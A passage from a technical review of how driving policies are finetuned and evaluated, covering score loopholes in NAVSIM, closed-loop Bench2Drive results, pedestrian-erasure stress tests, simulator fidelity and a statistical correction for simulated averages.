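| Zigzagging, in radians | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| Largest gap between plan and simulated path | 0.58 m → 0.89 m | 0.74 m → 0.75 m |

ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS rose by 0.042 while its lane keeping and direction compliance, which PDMS doesn't count, got worse. EPDMS counts both and still rose, because improvements in other terms outweighed the losses. Lane keeping fell in six of the seven before-and-after pairs that Zhu and colleagues tested on NAVSIM.

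NoRD was the exception, with improvements in its score and nearly all its other measurements. Training on a flawed score therefore doesn't have to make driving worse. Zhu and colleagues mention two possible explanations but didn't test either. NoRD started from a much lower score, which left more real faults to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have kept it from producing oddly shaped ones.

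The same effect appeared with TOAD, a method that searches for plans with a high predicted PDMS without changing the network. Within one round of search, the plan with the highest prediction gained 0.008 in actual PDMS, while direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. In a version of TOAD whose search target included direction, compliance rose slightly. This suggests that adding a missing term can protect the behaviour it measures, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

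ReCogDrive-2B's gain disappeared in NAVSIM's two-stage test, where the policy had to plan again from rendered images. Its combined EPDMS was 0.278 before finetuning and 0.270 after, a difference within the noise. The term for consistency between successive plans fell from 0.76 to 0.33 in the first stage. NoRD still improved, from 0.178 to 0.257.

### Gains that reverse with another controller

If successive plans disagree, the effect on driving depends on how closely the car follows each plan. Zhu and colleagues tested this in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves through recorded scenes. They used 288 scenes per condition, all from situations in which another planner had failed. Each drive lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second, and the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

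The researchers ran each policy with two execution interfaces, which turn a plan into motion in different ways. In playback, the simulator puts the car at the exact position planned for half a second later and takes its speed from the plan. In the other, a controller steers and accelerates a simplified model of a car, which can't follow every twist in the planned path. NAVSIM uses the same kind of controller to calculate PDMS. The scenes, scoring, random seeds and networks stayed the same, and each network's first plan was identical under both interfaces.

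| Policy | PDMS with controller | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

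Finetuning raised the scores of three of the five policies when the controller drove, but lowered them with playback. The 95% intervals for all six changes excluded zero. When the controller drove, Qwen-Drive, whose reward also included closeness to the logged path, left the road in 66 scenes before finetuning and 27 after. With playback, the number rose from 26 to 111. In earlier playback runs with reactive traffic, finetuning lowered the scores of the same three policies by similar amounts.

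The reversal seems to come from repeated replanning. When the researchers fixed Qwen-Drive's first plan and let the car follow it to the end, switching interfaces changed the finetuned policy's score by only 0.005. With replanning, most of its plans had the car slowing down, but the next plan usually set a higher speed for the same moment. These upward revisions averaged 2.17 m/s under playback, compared with 0.58 m/s under the controller. In one scene picked as an illustration, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

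These three policies improved when tested with the controller, which is closer to a real car than playback is, so it would be wrong to conclude that finetuning made them worse drivers. Zhu and colleagues say that a planner and controller working well together is not a flaw in a benchmark. But the improvement appeared only with that combination of policy and controller, and a developer who puts the policy in a car with a different controller can't assume it will carry over. We can't tell from the study how a real car's controller would compare with either interface.

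### Checks to run after finetuning

Scoring a policy on scenes kept out of training reveals overfitting, as it did with Curious-VLA. A developer needs two sets of these scenes, one for choosing the checkpoint and settings and another for scoring the chosen policy once. New scenes won't reveal that a policy is exploiting a flaw in the scoring formula, because every scene is scored with the same formula.

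New raters can catch an unsafe plan that scores well if they grade the finetuned policy's own plans. A person who sees that a plan ends in a collision has no reason to give it a 10 just because it stops within 4 metres of a safe plan. New raters would also show whether the policy has merely learned the original raters' habits. But they may share the original raters' bias if they work from the same instructions, and they are still judging a plan that nobody has driven.

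*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the training reward. For a driving policy, these could include the distance driven on the wrong side, the smallest gap to a pedestrian, and peak acceleration in both the plan and the resulting motion. These measures catch only the side effects that someone thought to measure. They also stop being an independent check once a developer uses them to choose between checkpoints.

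A worse diagnostic isn't always a problem. When Plan-R1, a policy tested in the nuPlan simulator, was finetuned on rule-based rewards, its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. The higher value is still far below NAVSIM's comfort limit of 4.13 m/s³, and the policy stayed on the road more often.

Component scores show trade-offs that a total score hides. Yang and colleagues warn that a composite reward may rise because the policy exploits an easy component, and they recommend analysing gains component by component. For ReCogDrive-2B, this would have shown that lane keeping fell while EPDMS rose. Component scores can also mislead. NoRD's progress term rose by 0.091 even though its cars drove slightly slower, because more plans passed the collision and road checks, and a plan that fails those checks gets no credit for progress.

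Component scores can't reveal behaviour that no component measures, such as wrong-way driving under PDMS. RFS has no components, because raters give each trajectory a single grade. A developer who wanted component scores would have to ask raters for separate grades on safety, legality and the other criteria. When a check finds a loophole, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends closing it and testing whether the behaviour persists.

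Running the policy with a different controller catches gains that depend on one way of executing plans, but it misses any fault that both setups share. For example, all the controller comparisons by Zhu and colleagues used recorded traffic, so a policy that relied on other drivers never reacting could have passed with both controllers. Failing with playback doesn't rule a policy out either, since no real car moves that way. A developer would learn more by testing changes a real vehicle could face, such as weaker brakes, a slippery road or a short steering delay.

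## How do finetuned policies fare in closed-loop and stress tests?

Most of the tests so far score a single plan or a few seconds of driving. Several developers have also tested their finetuned policies on whole routes, using the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive.

### What happens in a Bench2Drive run

Bench2Drive's 220 routes cover 44 types of scenario, an average of five routes per type. The simulator places the car at the start of a route, and the policy drives in closed loop, replanning as new images arrive. The scenario begins somewhere along the route, such as a pedestrian running out from behind a parked vehicle or a car door opening into the lane. The simulator logs every collision and traffic violation, and the route continues after a collision.

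The evaluator then calculates the Driving Score (DS) and the success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes on time without a violation. A car that hits another vehicle but still reaches its destination gets a DS of 60 for that route and fails it. A car that waits too long at a junction also fails, so the success rate isn't a collision rate either.

DS varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model, and the success rate is noisy too. If the 220 routes were a random sample, a success rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 3 points.

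### Where the training signals came from

DriveDPO, TakeAD and Drive My Way are three finetuned policies with Bench2Drive results. None of them learned from people comparing trajectories.

DriveDPO (Shang et al.) used rules to build its preference pairs. For each scene, the policy sampled 1,024 trajectories from a fixed set of 8,192. The preferred trajectory had the best combination of PDMS and closeness to the human path. The rejected trajectory was the one nearest the human path among those with a PDMS below 0.3, a score that usually means a collision or a departure from the road.

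The expert that took over in *TakeAD* was a program called PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator. It ran alongside the policy and took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering command differed from the policy's by more than 0.2. PDM-Lite's action then became the preferred one, and the policy's most likely action the rejected one. The researchers collected these takeovers on routes outside the test set, choosing types of scenario where the policy drove badly.

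TakeAD uses a variant of DPO called SimPO, which has no frozen reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid o) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid o) - \gamma\big) + \log\sigma(-\gamma)$$

Here $y_w$ is PDM-Lite's action, $y_l$ is the policy's most likely action, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.1. If the policy already ranks PDM-Lite's action first, the two actions are the same and the loss is zero. The loss has no reference policy, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its parent. Each round of finetuning begins with DAgger-style imitation of the takeovers mixed with the original driving data, which helps preserve ordinary driving.

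Real drivers did contribute to the third policy. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 30 people, who each drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. The paper finetuned SimLingo, a vision-language driving policy, without building preference pairs. It used GRPO with a reward for matching an individual driver's actions.

A second reward weighted safety, efficiency and comfort according to an instruction such as "I'm late for work". A language model proposed the weights, and experts reviewed them. The training signal therefore came from people, rules and a model. Under an aggressive instruction, the safety term allowed a shorter time to collision.

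### What the preference stage adds

TakeAD provides the clearest comparison between a parent policy and its finetuned versions.

| Finetuning | DS | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| One round, imitation of takeovers only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| One round, preference stage only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| One round, both | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Four rounds, both | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Adding the preference stage to imitation learning raised the driving score by 2.2 points, less than the usual variation between runs. The success rate rose by 5 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. The preference stage also helped when used alone, so it probably has some effect, but we can't tell how large it is from single scores.

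Four rounds raised the success rate by 15 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. That gain comes from imitation and preference training combined. A fifth round brought no further improvement.

The gain also carried over to Driving in Occlusion Simulation, a separate CARLA benchmark with hidden hazards, where the average DS rose from 68.2 to 76.7 without further training. TakeAD's open-loop displacement error got slightly worse, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so a developer who chose between parent and successor by that metric would have kept the parent.

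Shang and colleagues measured the separate effect of DriveDPO's preference stage only on NAVSIM. A version trained only to imitate human driving had a PDMS of 82.5. Adding rule-based scores to the first training stage raised it to 88.8, and DPO then raised it to 90.0, so most of the improvement over pure imitation came before DPO. The result also depended on how they chose rejected trajectories. PDMS reached only 89.3 when they rejected the sample with the lowest combined score.

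A more recent method also lacks a closed-loop comparison. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* uses rules to label individual trajectories as desirable or undesirable, without pairing them. Finetuning raised PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6, but the researchers left testing with reactive traffic for future work.

Drive My Way does have a closed-loop comparison with its parent, SimLingo, under three kinds of instruction.

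| Instruction | DS, parent → finetuned | Success rate, parent → finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 78.56 → 79.50 | 65.83% → 67.36% |
| Neutral | 78.15 → 82.03 | 65.85% → 70.95% |
| Conservative | 78.18 → 82.72 | 65.56% → 71.56% |

The researchers ended each route at the first collision, so these scores aren't comparable with standard Bench2Drive results, such as SimLingo's published DS of 85.07. All three DS gains are smaller than the usual variation between runs. Wang and colleagues think the improvement is likely due to the new safety reward, which every finetuned version in the comparison had. The results therefore don't show that imitating individual drivers makes a policy safer.

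### A PDMS of 90.0 and a success rate of 30.6%

DriveDPO had a PDMS of 90.0 on NAVSIM, the highest among the learned policies in its comparison. On Bench2Drive, it had a driving score of 62.02 and a success rate of 30.62%. Shang and colleagues trained a separate network for each benchmark, using that benchmark's own training data. Even so, a reader who saw only the NAVSIM score would hardly expect the method to fail more than two-thirds of the Bench2Drive routes.

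Some of the difference comes from the length of the test. On NAVSIM, roughly 3% of DriveDPO's four-second plans ended in an at-fault collision or off the road. If a drive lasts 40 seconds and each four-second stretch has an independent 3% chance of such a failure, about 74% of drives would have no such failure. The rest could come from Bench2Drive's harder scenarios, drift, the time limit and violations that PDMS doesn't count.

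DriveDPO's closed-loop result is close to that of TCP, an older policy with a driving score of 59.90 and a success rate of 30.00%. DriveDPO reports no Bench2Drive result for the version without DPO, so it is unclear whether the preference stage improved closed-loop driving, worsened it or made no difference.

### Whether collisions fell

None of the three papers reports a closed-loop collision rate for its finetuned policy, but each contains some indirect evidence. DPO raised the collision term in DriveDPO's NAVSIM score from 97.9 to 98.5. If the mix of collision types stayed the same, that means nearly 30% fewer collisions, but the test covers only four-second plans among recorded traffic.

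TakeAD's success rate on routes that test emergency braking rose from 37% to 57%. Any collision makes a route a failure, so the finetuned policy probably had fewer collisions on these routes, but it still failed 43% of them.

In the Drive My Way comparison, SimLingo failed 34% of routes under conservative instructions, and the finetuned policy failed 28%. These figures are upper limits on the share of routes that ended in a collision, since some failures could be time-outs or red-light violations. The finetuned policy may therefore not have collided on fewer routes than SimLingo.

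DS can rise while infractions get worse. TakeAD's parent policy tended to remain stationary after stopping, so the researchers added a rule that applies the throttle for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Route completion rose from 77% to 91% and DS from 56.3 to 61.8, but the infraction score, where 1 means no penalties, fell from 0.77 to 0.67. Some of that fall is expected, because a car that drives further has more opportunities to commit infractions. The success rate stayed at about 25%. The rule raised DS by more than twice as much as adding the preference stage to imitation did.

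A good average score can also hide worse driving for a particular user. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy an aggressive instruction while it was imitating one of their drivers, its DS on emergency-braking routes fell from 95.1 to 84.0 and its average speed rose from 8.1 to 9.6 m/s. There were only three of these routes, so a single infraction could explain the drop. Even so, anyone testing a personalised policy should check the results for each combination of driver and instruction.

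### Repairing failures without creating new ones

Finetuning can fix some unsafe drives but make some safe ones unsafe, and Guan and Li (2026) counted both in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. They ran a neural driving policy through 1,708 closed-loop scenarios in the nuPlan simulator, and it collided or left the road in 244 of them. They then compared two ways of repairing the policy using training data from scenarios where it had driven unsafely. Neither method used preference data.

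One was ordinary reinforcement learning, which changed all the network's parameters. The other froze the policy and added a correction that is active only part of the time:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\pi(s)$ is the original plan, $\delta(s)$ is a learned correction and $g(s)$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. One network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the original policy will stay safe from this state. A second network estimates whether a correction could bring the car back to a state the original policy can handle. The gate opens when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and it closes when the first rises above 0.9. While the gate is closed, the car follows the original plan.

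| Result | Editing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, out of 244 | 117 | 111 |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe, out of 1,464 | 13 | 593 |
| Unsafe scenarios afterwards, out of 1,708 | 140 | 726 |

The last row is calculated from the paper's figures. Reinforcement learning repaired almost as many scenarios as editing did, but it nearly tripled the total number of unsafe ones. Guan and Li report that editing reduced safety incidents by 48%, but this figure counts only the repairs. The reduction is 43% when the 13 new failures are included.

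Preference finetuning could cause similar damage, but this experiment doesn't measure how much. Its reinforcement learning used only scenarios where the policy had failed. DPO and GRPO penalize moving away from the parent policy, and TakeAD mixes in the original driving data. These precautions may prevent much of the damage, and a developer can check by rerunning every scenario that the parent handled safely.

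Guan and Li also prove that their edited policy remains safe after any disturbance the car can recover from. The proof assumes exact knowledge of which states are safe and a world that responds predictably. The tested version relied on estimates from neural networks, and its 13 new failures show that the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

One of Guan and Li's examples also shows how much the results depend on the definition of safety. A car is slowing for a red light when a vehicle that was waiting at the side pulls out. Under the original policy, the car brakes harder and the two collide. Under the edited policy, it speeds up in short bursts and gets past with 0.53 metres to spare. Guan and Li count only collisions and road departures as unsafe, so crossing on red wouldn't count as a failure. The other vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the car does.

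### Hazards that Bench2Drive leaves out

Even a policy that does well on Bench2Drive may fail in common situations that the benchmark covers poorly. For *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) built 100 new routes with work zones, jaywalking pedestrians, and vulnerable road users hidden by vehicles and buildings. They scored two policies with high published scores, LEAD and SimLingo, on these routes with Bench2Drive's own software.

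| Test | Routes | LEAD: DS | LEAD: routes with a collision | SimLingo: DS | SimLingo: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, as published | 220 | 94.7 | – | 85.1 | – |
| Work zones | 75 | 39.1 | 36% | 33.3 | 45% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.6 | 70% | 55.8 | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.7 | 60% | 69.7 | 40% |
| All Safe2Drive routes | 100 | 40.0 | 43% | 41.0 | 45% |

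SimLingo and LEAD were both trained by imitation. SimLingo imitated PDM-Lite and also trained on language tasks. Neither policy had preference finetuning, so the fall in their scores reveals gaps in Bench2Drive's coverage but doesn't test whether preference finetuning works. Both had trained in the same CARLA towns, so unfamiliar towns don't explain the fall. Drive My Way was finetuned from SimLingo, so running it on these routes would show whether its new safety reward helps with hazards outside the benchmark.

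Work zones make up three quarters of the routes, so they dominate the averages. LEAD had collisions on seven of the ten jaywalking routes and SimLingo on five, which is too small a difference to rank the policies. Weather mattered more for SimLingo, which uses only cameras, than for LEAD, which also has lidar and radar. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 16 of 33 routes on stormy nights, compared with 6 of 34 on clear days, while LEAD showed no such increase.

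Some of the collisions may have been almost unavoidable by the time the hazard appeared. In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child appears in SimLingo's camera 0.65 seconds before the car hits them at 35.9 km/h. At that speed, the car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds. A driver who reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would still hit the child at about 24 km/h. Earlier braking would have made the impact less severe, but avoiding it would probably have required a slower approach. Sahu and colleagues report no runs by a human or an expert program, so it is unclear how many of the 100 routes a good driver could complete safely.

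The proposed SafeDriving Score adds penalties for hitting work-zone objects and for failing to slow down before a collision. LEAD scores 11.9 and SimLingo 15.3, both much lower than their DS values. The added safety penalties lower the scores only to 36.9 for LEAD and 37.6 for SimLingo. The rest of the drop comes from multiplying those scores by comfort scores of 0.32 and 0.41, respectively. The collision rates are more informative about safety.

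### Removing the pedestrian from the scene

A policy can avoid pedestrians in a test without responding to them, for example because it plans to drive only a short distance and may never reach them. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real camera images and checked whether the policy's plan changed.

Researchers tested six released policies. In each image, software cut out a pedestrian near the car's path and filled in the background. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. Another edit kept the pedestrian but made the image look like a night scene. The researchers then compared the first 2.5 seconds of the policies' plans for each version.

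The recorded car was stationary in many of the 246 NAVSIM scenes, so the researchers also gave the policies input speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian really went. Seeing the pedestrian should have changed those plans, but only 15 (1.9%) moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. On average, the night edit moved every policy's plans more than removing the pedestrian did. Some of that movement could be reasonable, since a careful driver may slow down at night.

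For a second set of images, from nuScenes, Yang and colleagues calculated a measure called hazard sensitivity. It covers cases where the plan made without the pedestrian comes within a metre of them:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{1}{4}\big[\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh(\Delta S)\big]$$

Each $\Delta$ is the plan's value with the pedestrian visible minus its value with the pedestrian erased. $A$ is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is the smallest gap in metres, clipped to between 0 and 1. $T$ is the time until the plan first comes within a metre of the pedestrian, divided by 2.5 seconds, and $S$ is the average gap in metres. A hazard sensitivity of 0 means that seeing the pedestrian did not make the plan safer overall.

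| Measure | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned distance relative to the human's | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Hazard sensitivity | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Correlation of sensitivity with the braking required | −0.18 | −0.23 | 0.13 |

AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, both vision-language policies, planned to drive about as far as the human did and hardly responded to the pedestrian. Their responses were no stronger in more dangerous scenes. Training for AutoVLA and an earlier Alpamayo model included reinforcement learning on rule-based scores. The study doesn't include versions from before that training, so it can't show whether finetuning changed how the policies respond to pedestrians.

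Yang and colleagues found that policies that planned to drive farther tended to collide more. DiffusionDrive, the most cautious by this measure, planned to drive half as far as the human driver. SimLingo planned to drive more than twice as far as the human and had the highest rate of plans that came close to a pedestrian within 1.5 seconds. It was trained only in simulation, so its unfamiliarity with real images may explain some of its behaviour.

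The number of scenes needed depends on what is being measured. Results stabilized within 51 images for planned distance and within 14 for sensitivity to lighting, but sensitivity to hazards required hundreds. Testing on hundreds of images is still far less work than building a simulator for a new city.

The check is an open-loop stress test, so a policy that would brake half a second later gets no credit. The invented speeds could also worsen the plans of policies that receive several past images, because those images may show a stationary car. But the invented speeds don't seem to explain the low rate of avoidance, since 1 of the 53 relevant plans (also 1.9%) avoided the pedestrian at the recorded speeds.

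A developer could run this check on the same images before and after preference finetuning to help explain a fall in simulated collisions. If hazard sensitivity has risen, the policy responds more to pedestrians. If only the planned distance has fallen, the policy may be avoiding collisions just by covering less distance, and the benefit could disappear when the policy has to keep up with traffic.

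## How far can a simulator's results be trusted on the road?

A closed-loop result, such as a Bench2Drive score, shows how a policy drives with one simulator's images, road users and physics. Each of these differs from reality, and the differences can make a policy look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Three ways to build a simulated road

In CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, artists model the streets, cars and pedestrians, and a game engine draws them from the tested car's viewpoint. The images don't look much like those from a real camera. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) describes an early method for dealing with this difference, in which a network learned to translate between simulated and real images while it learned to drive. The resulting policy drove 3 km between interventions on a real-world lane-following task.

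HUGSIM and AlpaSim reconstruct scenes from recorded drives using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images. They can then render the scene from positions the recording car never occupied. AlpaSim's default renderer is NVIDIA's NuRec.

A generative world model produces the images with a video network instead. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving video. The network starts from one camera frame, a text description of weather and lighting, and a drawing of the lanes with a box around each road user. The policy's action moves the car in the drawing, the network generates the next matching frames, and the policy plans again. According to the same paper, Waymo's world model generates both camera and lidar data from driving inputs, scene layouts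 and text.

| Simulator | What it reproduces well | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine (CARLA) | Consistent geometry from any viewpoint, staged hazards, exact repeats | The look and variety of real streets |
| Reconstruction (HUGSIM, AlpaSim) | A real place, seen from near the recorded path | Views far from that path, walking pedestrians, new weather |
| World model (OmniDreams) | Storms, unusual objects, walking pedestrians | Image quality on long drives, and anything the network invents |

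OmniDreams generates only the appearance of road users. Their movements come from another source, such as a recording, so a realistic-looking pedestrian may still fail to react to the car.

### Errors in the camera images

Rendering errors usually make a policy look more dangerous than it is, because the policy may brake or swerve for a blur that no real camera would show. They can also make it look safer, for instance if a simulated pedestrian is easier to see at night than a real one.

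NVIDIA's researchers measured image quality with the Fréchet video distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real clips are more alike. They replayed the same car trajectories in NuRec and OmniDreams. The two were comparable near the recorded path, but NuRec's images got much worse as the car moved away from it. OmniDreams's images got worse over time, with the distance rising from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five.

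These figures don't show whether a policy drives differently as a result. In their survey of post-training, Yang and colleagues argue that a world model used for training needs to get collisions, other drivers' reactions and rule violations right, not just pixels. A world model used for testing needs to get them right too.

*ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports driving scores on real and rendered images for a policy that learned from rule-based scores without imitation. The policy picks from a fixed set of trajectories. With one image network, using all 16,384 trajectories gave an EPDMS of 76.1 on the real images of NAVSIM's navhard set, compared with 73.4 for half of them. On the rendered images of the second stage, the half set scored higher, at 59.9 compared with 50.5, so a developer who looked only at those images would choose the version that does worse on real ones.

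Scores on rendered images are lower partly because the second stage starts the car away from the human path, which is harder for any policy. The collision term for PDM-Closed, a planner that receives exact positions and no images, fell from 94.4 in the first stage to 88.1 in the second. The term for the best version of ZTRS fell only slightly more, from 98.9 to 91.1.

A simulator that uses a world model can also fail to detect a collision. NVIDIA's researchers trained a version of OmniDreams that keeps an unusual object in the video after a tester paints it into the first frame, even if the simulator has no bounding box for the object. A collision check that relies on bounding boxes would then miss the car driving through the object.

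### Errors in how other road users behave

Recorded traffic makes a policy look more dangerous when the policy drives more slowly than the recorded car did, because the vehicle behind doesn't brake. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 6.9% across 574 reconstructed scenes, with rear collisions making up 5.3 percentage points. If the traffic in those runs followed its recordings, many of the rear collisions would probably not happen on the road, where a following driver can slow down. But recorded traffic can also make a policy look safer, as with the close cut-ins that Wang and colleagues warn about.

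Counting only collisions that are the policy's fault removes many false ones. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the driver-assistance software openpilot, describes an AlpaSim competition that uses this rule with recorded traffic. However, the rule may also leave out rear collisions that the policy provokes by braking for no reason.

The hardest scenes in the HUGSIM simulator contain aggressive vehicles that may deliberately hit the tested car. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of them pass through other vehicles on the way, which makes a policy look more dangerous than it would be in physically possible traffic. Even a planner that received exact positions instead of images covered only 24% of the route in extreme scenes, compared with 84% in easy ones.

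Reactive traffic isn't necessarily realistic either. Xiong and colleagues trained that planner by having copies of it drive among one another, then let it control vehicles in recorded scenes. It scored 0.86 out of 1 for overall realism but 0.51 for speed and acceleration. A policy tested in this traffic would encounter vehicles that keep sensible distances but speed up and slow down in less realistic ways.

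### Errors in vehicle dynamics and timing

A simulated car that brakes and steers without delay makes a policy look safer than it is. At 50 km/h, a delay of 250 milliseconds means the car travels another 3.5 metres before the brakes act. NVIDIA researchers added a control delay of about this length in the company's DRIVE Sim simulator (*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). They say the policy recovered effectively, but they show videos instead of failure rates.

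Timing errors can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is. OmniDreams generates video in short chunks, and the car must follow its current plan until the next chunk begins. Policies tested in it therefore replan every 533 milliseconds, compared with every 100 milliseconds in the usual Alpamayo 1.5 test. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7.4 metres between plans instead of 1.4, so the policy reacts later.

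Zhu and colleagues found that the way a simulator executes plans can reverse the apparent effect of finetuning. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a four-legged robot 200 speed commands on real ground and in simulation, and measured how far it missed each commanded speed. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, the largest measured mismatch between simulated and real motion in these studies. This doesn't show whether the simulator made the robot look better or worse. A car on a dry road is probably easier to model, and for real cars the same study found a correlation above 0.9 between simulated and real distance from the lane centre.

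### How the choice of scenes changes the result

A policy looks more dangerous than it would be in ordinary traffic if it is tested on a set of difficult scenes, and safer if the set leaves out the hazards it handles badly. Aggressive vehicles appear in 170 of HUGSIM's 345 scenarios, much more often than any driver would meet them.

The choice of scenes can also change which policy scores higher. On HUGSIM's full set, which includes scenarios that its developers haven't released, UniAD scores 0.289 and the policy LTF scores 0.248. On 88 scenarios derived from the nuScenes dataset, Xiong and colleagues list UniAD at 0.224 and LTF at 0.360. *ZTRS* reports 0.180 for LTF on the public scenarios, so LTF has three different published scores under the same benchmark name. Differences in scoring code may explain part of the variation.

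Rules about which moments count have a similar effect. In the test of Alpamayo 1.5, which runs in AlpaSim, a collision or road departure counts only while the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path. This excludes incidents where NuRec's images are unreliable, but a policy that drifts 5 metres and then crashes gets no penalty for the crash. The competition that *Lao Siji* describes also runs in AlpaSim, but there a car that moves 4 metres or more sideways out of the route corridor scores zero for the whole drive.

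### How the scoring code changes the result

Two teams can run the same policy through the same scenes and still get different scores. HUGSIM's closed-loop score, HD-Score, is

$$\mathrm{HD} = R_c \times \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} NC_t \times DAC_t \times \frac{5\,TTC_t + 2\,COM_t}{7}$$

where $T$ is the number of moments scored and $R_c$ is the share of the route completed. The other terms cover collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, as in NAVSIM. Xiong and colleagues found that HUGSIM's code applied the last two to the policy's plan at each moment instead of the car's actual driving. They rewrote three terms.

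| Term | HUGSIM's code | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Shifts the planned path forward by 0.5 and 1 second of travel and checks it against other vehicles frozen in place; pass or fail | Moves the car and other vehicles forward at their current velocities for up to 1 second; partial credit |
| Comfort | Checks acceleration, jerk and turning in the plan | Checks the same limits over 1 second of actual driving |
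| Route completion | Counts recorded camera positions, with full marks at 90% | Measures distance along the whole route |

Suppose a car follows another at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, and both hold their speed. HUGSIM's code treats the car in front as stationary, so the planned path runs into it and the time-to-collision term is 0. If every other term is perfect, that moment scores 2/7, or 0.29. In the corrected version, both cars move, the gap stays at 20 metres and the moment scores 1.

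The error can also make a situation look safer than it is. If a car from a side street will hit the tested car in 0.6 seconds, freezing the side-street car outside the lane can give a score of 1. The corrected time-to-collision term is 0.6, which lowers the score to 0.71.

Xiong and colleagues' camera-based policy scores 0.490 with the corrected terms, and the best published competitor in their comparison scores 0.452. If the competitor's score comes from HUGSIM's original code, the 0.038 lead could be due to the scoring instead of the driving. Developers can check this by saving every drive and scoring it with both versions of the code.

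### Matching simulated drives with real ones

To validate a simulator, developers run the policy on the road, rebuild each recorded scene in simulation, and run the same version there from the same starting point. They then compare outcomes, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, to check whether the simulator's average is too high or too low, whether the same scenes are dangerous in simulation and on the road, and whether policies rank in the same order in both.

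*Cam2Sim* (2026) recorded a research vehicle on an urban road with three bends and parked cars, then compared the real drive with both a reconstruction and a simulation-only baseline. The baseline is a useful control because it can show whether the reconstruction's more realistic images bring the policy's behaviour closer to the real drive, but one road is too little evidence to validate a simulator for a city.

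A comparison between two simulators cannot replace road data, because the two could agree and still be wrong about the road. NVIDIA's researchers ran four policies through 501 scenes in both NuRec and OmniDreams, and the policies ranked the same by total incidents in each. The researchers call this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, but it shows only that the two simulators agree about these policies. Three of the four policies were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and most simulators would probably rank those three correctly.

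### Correcting a simulated average

Matched drives can also correct a simulator's average. Let $R_i$ be the result of matched drive $i$ on the road and $S_i$ its result in simulation. With $n$ matched drives and $N$ further simulated drives $S'_j$ in other scenes, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - S_i)$$

The first term averages the large set of simulated drives, and the second adds the average error measured on the matched ones. If both sets of scenes are random samples of the driving the policy will do after release, the simulator's bias cancels:

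$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mu}] = \mathbb{E}[S] + \mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}[R]$$

If the two sets are also independent, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_S}{n}$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of real and simulated results and $\rho$ is their correlation. When $N$ is very large and the two standard deviations are equal, the estimate is more precise than road data alone only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

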